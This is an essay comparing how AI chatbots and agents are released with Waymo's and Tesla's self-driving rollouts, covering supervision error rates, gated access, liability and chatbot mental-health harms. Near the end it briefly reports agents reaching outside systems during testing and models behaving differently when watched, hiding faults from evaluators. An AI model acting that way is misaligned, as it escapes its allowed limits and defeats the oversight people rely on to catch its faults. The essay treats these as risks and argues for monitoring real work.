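ChatGPT resembles FSD in the most visible ways. Both have a huge number of users and work almost anywhere, and OpenAI and Tesla both tell users to check what the software does. OpenAI was less selective about its first users, because it had nothing like Tesla's driving score.

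The resemblance is weaker in how well users can catch errors. A driver who sees the car heading for a lane divider knows that something is wrong. Someone who asks a chatbot whether two drugs are safe together usually doesn't know enough to recognize a wrong answer. In the f × m model, m, the share of dangerous errors that the supervisor misses, may be close to 1 on the questions where people most need help.

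Timothy B. Lee argued in Understanding AI in 2024 that language models suit work where accuracy matters little or a person checks the output. The rule is sensible, but a developer can't make hundreds of millions of users follow it.

In IEEE Spectrum's 2023 article *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*, Missy Cummings, an engineer who has advised NHTSA, wrote that language models and self-driving cars both make statistical guesses about what comes next, but that a language model "may give you nonsense" while a car can kill you. That contrast now looks overstated. First Things' *The Twisted Consequences of Chatbots*, an essay that holds up Waymo as the better example, reports that seven lawsuits were filed against OpenAI on one day in November 2025, four of which blamed ChatGPT for suicides.

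The essay also cites OpenAI's estimate that 0.15 per cent of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is 1.2 million people a week. The essay asks how many casualties are tolerable, but this estimate counts people in distress, many of whom would have been in distress without ChatGPT. ChatGPT may have helped some of them and harmed others. Waymo's injury rate is informative because it can be compared with the rate for human drivers. To make such a comparison for ChatGPT, researchers would need to know how similar people fared without it.

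The law is not yet clear on who pays when a chatbot causes harm. First Things reports that in May 2025 a Florida judge let a product-liability claim against the chatbot company Character.AI go forward. The company and Google, its backer, settled five such cases in January 2026, before any had set a precedent. One lesson in *What Automated Driving Can Teach Us About Generative AI*, by the law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2023), is that existing law still applies. For now, it applies less predictably to chatbots than to driverless taxis, whose operators cannot blame a driver.

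### Restricted models and Waymo's gates

Anthropic restricted the release of Claude Mythos Preview, much as Waymo gates its rollout, but it mainly limited who could use the model. Waymo limits where its cars may drive and lets almost any adult ride within that area. The organizations Anthropic approved also had far more say over what the system did than a taxi passenger has.

This difference is justified because much of the risk from a language model depends on what the user wants. A passenger can choose a destination but can't order the car to attack someone, whereas a model's skill at finding security flaws is useful to both a bank's defenders and a thief.

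Developers also limit tasks, as Anthropic did when it blocked cybersecurity work in Claude Fable 5. But Waymo opens streets only after testing its software for them, while a developer that uses a classifier to block a few subjects leaves all the others open, whether or not anyone has tested the model on them.

Waymo also takes longer to widen access than OpenAI did with GPT-6 Astra, whose first stage lasted only a day. According to *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026), Waymo's Austin service began in a limited area that grew as data confirmed the cars' performance in local traffic. The early users of a restricted model are also a poor sample of the public. A bank's security team, for example, can report whether the model finds security flaws, but not how a lonely teenager will talk to it.

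To copy Waymo's gates more closely, a developer would limit an agent to one kind of work with reversible effects, such as editing a test copy of a program without internet access, and add permissions as the agent built up a good record. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor recommend something similar in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They apply to AI the security principle of "least privilege", which means giving a system only the access it needs for its job. Cummings wants regulators to define operating boundaries for AI systems and issue permits, but she opposes a ban or a pause.

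### Agents and driverless cars

An agent that works unsupervised for hours is much like a driverless car, because no one is there to stop a mistake before it takes effect. Some faults appear only under those conditions. Lee describes how, in 2023, driverless cars in San Francisco blocked fire engines and got stuck among firefighters. The cars were too cautious. A safety driver would have moved them within seconds, so the problem became serious only after the companies removed the drivers. The long-running model that OpenAI gave to its employees had the opposite fault of being too persistent.

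However, agents lack a record of outcomes like Waymo's, because a security flaw in a program they write may cause damage long after the task is logged as complete. This is less of a problem for ordinary coding mistakes, since tests and error reports reveal many of them quickly.

It is also unclear how to measure an agent's exposure. In a 2025 conversation with Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel said that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles, or every seven years. An agent that made one mistake in the amount of code a person writes in seven years would make it much sooner, because it writes code constantly. The agent could therefore look very safe if its mistakes were counted per line of code, but fairly dangerous if they were counted per month.

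### When a person reviews an agent's code

Many coding agents do have a supervisor, because a programmer reads their changes before using them. The f × m model then needs one more term, N, the number of changes per week, because an agent can multiply its output, while a car drives only as far as its owner needs to go. The number of dangerous flaws that get past the reviewer each week is N × f × m. The figures below are invented and assume that the programmer spends 20 hours a week on reviews.

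| | Older agent | Newer agent |
|---|---|---|
| Changes per week (N) | 20 | 200 |
| Share with a dangerous flaw (f) | 1 in 20 | 1 in 200 |
| Time to review each change | 1 hour | 6 minutes |
| Share of flaws the reviewer misses (m) | 1 in 5 | 4 in 5 |
| Flaws that get through (N × f × m) | 1 every five weeks | 4 every five weeks |

The newer agent makes dangerous mistakes a tenth as often, yet four times as many get past the reviewer. This is partly because the reviewer lacks time and partly because they have to read about 200 changes to find one dangerous flaw. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that a person who must approve every action will usually end up approving actions without properly checking them, or that the company will lose business to a less careful competitor.

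Research on driving gives some support to that worry. In Physics Today's *Q&A* (2026), Cummings describes measuring people's brain activity during four hours in a driving simulator. It dropped after about 20 minutes on average, even though they were doing the driving. Krikorian (2026), in *My Self-Driving Car Crash*, argues that FSD's near-perfect performance makes drivers complacent, and gives his own crash as an example. Neither source measures how well people review code.

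A code reviewer has some advantages over a driver. The reviewer can stop, run the program, ask a colleague and often undo a change. A company can also measure m, the share of flaws the reviewer misses, safely by planting known flaws in a test copy. If the reviewer misses 10 of 50, m is about 20 per cent, although with so few flaws it could be anywhere from 10 to 34 per cent. If the same reviewer finds 40 real flaws in 1,000 changes, there were probably about 50, so f, the rate of flaws per change, is about 5 per cent.

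Both estimates will be too low if the planted flaws are easier to spot than real ones. Even so, this is better evidence about supervision than Tesla has published. Tesla can't safely plant errors in traffic, but AI developers and their customers could run such trials all the time.

### Waymo as a model for AI

First Things quotes a line in which Waymo contrasted its work with AI applications that "optimize for capability first and layer on safety later". In a later post, Waymo called improving a driver-assistance system until it can drive alone a "false summit". Waymo has a commercial interest in both claims, and Tesla did eventually get from supervised driving to driverless taxis, though through stages much like Waymo's. But the "false summit" warning applies well to AI agents, because a chat assistant's success while people check its answers is weak evidence that it can act without them.

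AI safety researchers have also taken an interest in Waymo's methods. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the company's 2020 paper on safety readiness, as well as proposals for frontier AI safety cases.

Narayanan and Kapoor believe that careful companies also did better in business. They contrast Waymo with Cruise, which lost its licence, and Uber, which had to sell its self-driving unit. But four companies are a small sample, and Tesla, which they class as aggressive, has kept gaining FSD customers.

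They also point out that people can usually trace a transport accident to a faulty product, which damages the company's reputation at once, whereas harm from social media is much harder to trace. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transport and others to resemble social media. The harm from a chatbot's bad personal advice seems closer to that of social media, so the chatbot's developer would have less commercial reason to be as careful as Waymo.

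### What broad release can find

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Bloomberg that the only way to address AI's risks is "to ship product and learn", according to First Things. There is good evidence that public use exposes faults testers missed. Narayanan and Kapoor cite Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which behaved bizarrely in long conversations that its developers evidently had not expected, and Google's Gemini image generator, which Google seems never to have tested on historical figures.

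These examples also show that testing was poor, since a few people could have found either fault in an afternoon. Finding a fault doesn't guarantee that developers will fix it, or that others will learn from it. More than two years after the Bing episode, OpenAI said that ChatGPT's safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It was responding to questions about a 16-year-old user who had killed himself. OpenAI later reported that, by its own standards, GPT-5 gave undesirable responses 65 to 80 per cent less often across several mental-health topics.

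A better argument for broad release is that nobody knows in advance which questions to test. In *What the AI safety movement can learn from the self-driving industry*, Lee (2024) recalls a survey that asked whether a driverless car should swerve into a wall to avoid a motorcycle, and calls for a more specific debate about safety. Waymo's cars turned out to have a much stranger problem, in which the software classified the car as blocking a school bus and drove it around the bus.

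### Doubts about the comparison

The Star's *AI and self-driving cars were once practically synonymous* (2024) calls generative AI "a totally different type of AI model" and notes that cars don't raise problems such as copyright and deepfakes. The harms do differ, but the technical distinction has weakened, since Waymo now uses a vision-language model trained with Google's Gemini to interpret unusual scenes.

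Patel also objected that much of the work on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now provide, and that running another copy of a model is far cheaper than building another car. Karpathy agreed that software can spread much faster than anything physical, but he doubted that the models had solved perception and common sense, because they still make many mistakes.

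Karpathy calls progress in self-driving a "march of nines", in which going from 99 to 99.9 per cent reliability takes as much work as going from 90 to 99. He estimates that Tesla managed two or three such steps in his five years there. He expects important software to improve in the same way, where one mistake could expose millions of people's personal data.

His argument is about how long reliable AI will take, so it supports neither company's approach to release. He does call Tesla's strategy more scalable than Waymo's, but he was talking about cars, and he used to run Tesla's programme.

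Koopman's comparison is also limited. In the Center for Auto Safety interview *Artificial Intelligence and Auto Safety with Phil Koopman*, he describes using robotaxis as a source of lessons for embodied AI, meaning AI that controls physical machines. He lists harmful content from generative AI among his safety concerns for such systems, but that is not a view on how companies should release chatbots.

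### Where the comparison breaks down

Tesla's customers may be careless, but hardly any want FSD to crash. When a developer opens a model that can break into computers to the public, some of the new users will be attackers, and they will try to hide their discoveries from the developer. The public then bears the harm while the developer learns little from it. This weakens the case for broad release of the most dangerous capabilities.

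Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a model can't distinguish a persuasive email meant for marketing from one meant for fraud, so restrictions on the model will either block useful work or fail to stop attackers. They would rely on other defences, such as email filters, and want defenders to have powerful AI tools. They are probably right about emails. But for unknown security flaws, giving defenders access first, as Anthropic did with Mythos, serves their aim better than giving everyone access at once.

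Waymo can study an area's streets before it sends in driverless cars, but nobody can list everything that people will ask a chatbot. Cummings adds that the same question can produce a different answer each time. If a model answers a question dangerously 1 per cent of the time, testers would have to ask it about 300 times for a 95 per cent chance of seeing the fault. Both problems weaken the case for gates that rely on tests, and strengthen the case for broad release where mistakes do little harm and are easy to notice.

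Copies of the same software can also fail together. In December 2025 a fire at a San Francisco substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses and knocked out traffic signals across a third of the city. Noema's *Why We Demand Perfect Machines Yet Tolerate Human Carnage* describes how requests from Waymo's cars to confirm that it was safe to proceed reached remote staff faster than they could answer. Several cars were stuck at the same dark junctions.

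ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in 2025, while Waymo had around 4,000 cars almost a year later. Every copy of a model has the same faults, which at this scale is a strong reason not to release a new model to everyone on the same day. Limiting the number of users reduces the harm even if nobody can predict the fault.

A car can injure only the people near it, but stolen data or malicious code can spread to other countries and remain there after the developer withdraws the model. This is another reason for caution about broad release, but it also makes gated release less effective. If Waymo sends 50 cars to a new city, most of the risk stays in that city, whereas 50 users of a powerful agent could put people anywhere at risk. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI systems to be shown to work reliably on less important tasks before anyone trusts them with consequential decisions. But in 2026, agents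 reached outside systems during tests and training, a stage that was supposed to be safe, before the public had access to them.

Finally, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested. A car's software can fail on the road after passing on a closed course, but nobody expects it to hide a fault on purpose. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have shown some deceptive behaviour. They regard this as an engineering problem, partly because developers can examine a model's internal workings. If developers can't solve it, good test results will be much weaker evidence of safety, and any safety case that depends on them will be weaker too.

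This weakens the case for gates more than the case for broad release, because gates depend on tests. But a model that behaves well whenever it expects to be watched could also go through months of ordinary use without anyone noticing the problem. Developers would have to monitor its real work, including work it has no reason to think anyone will check, and be able to stop it before the damage spreads.
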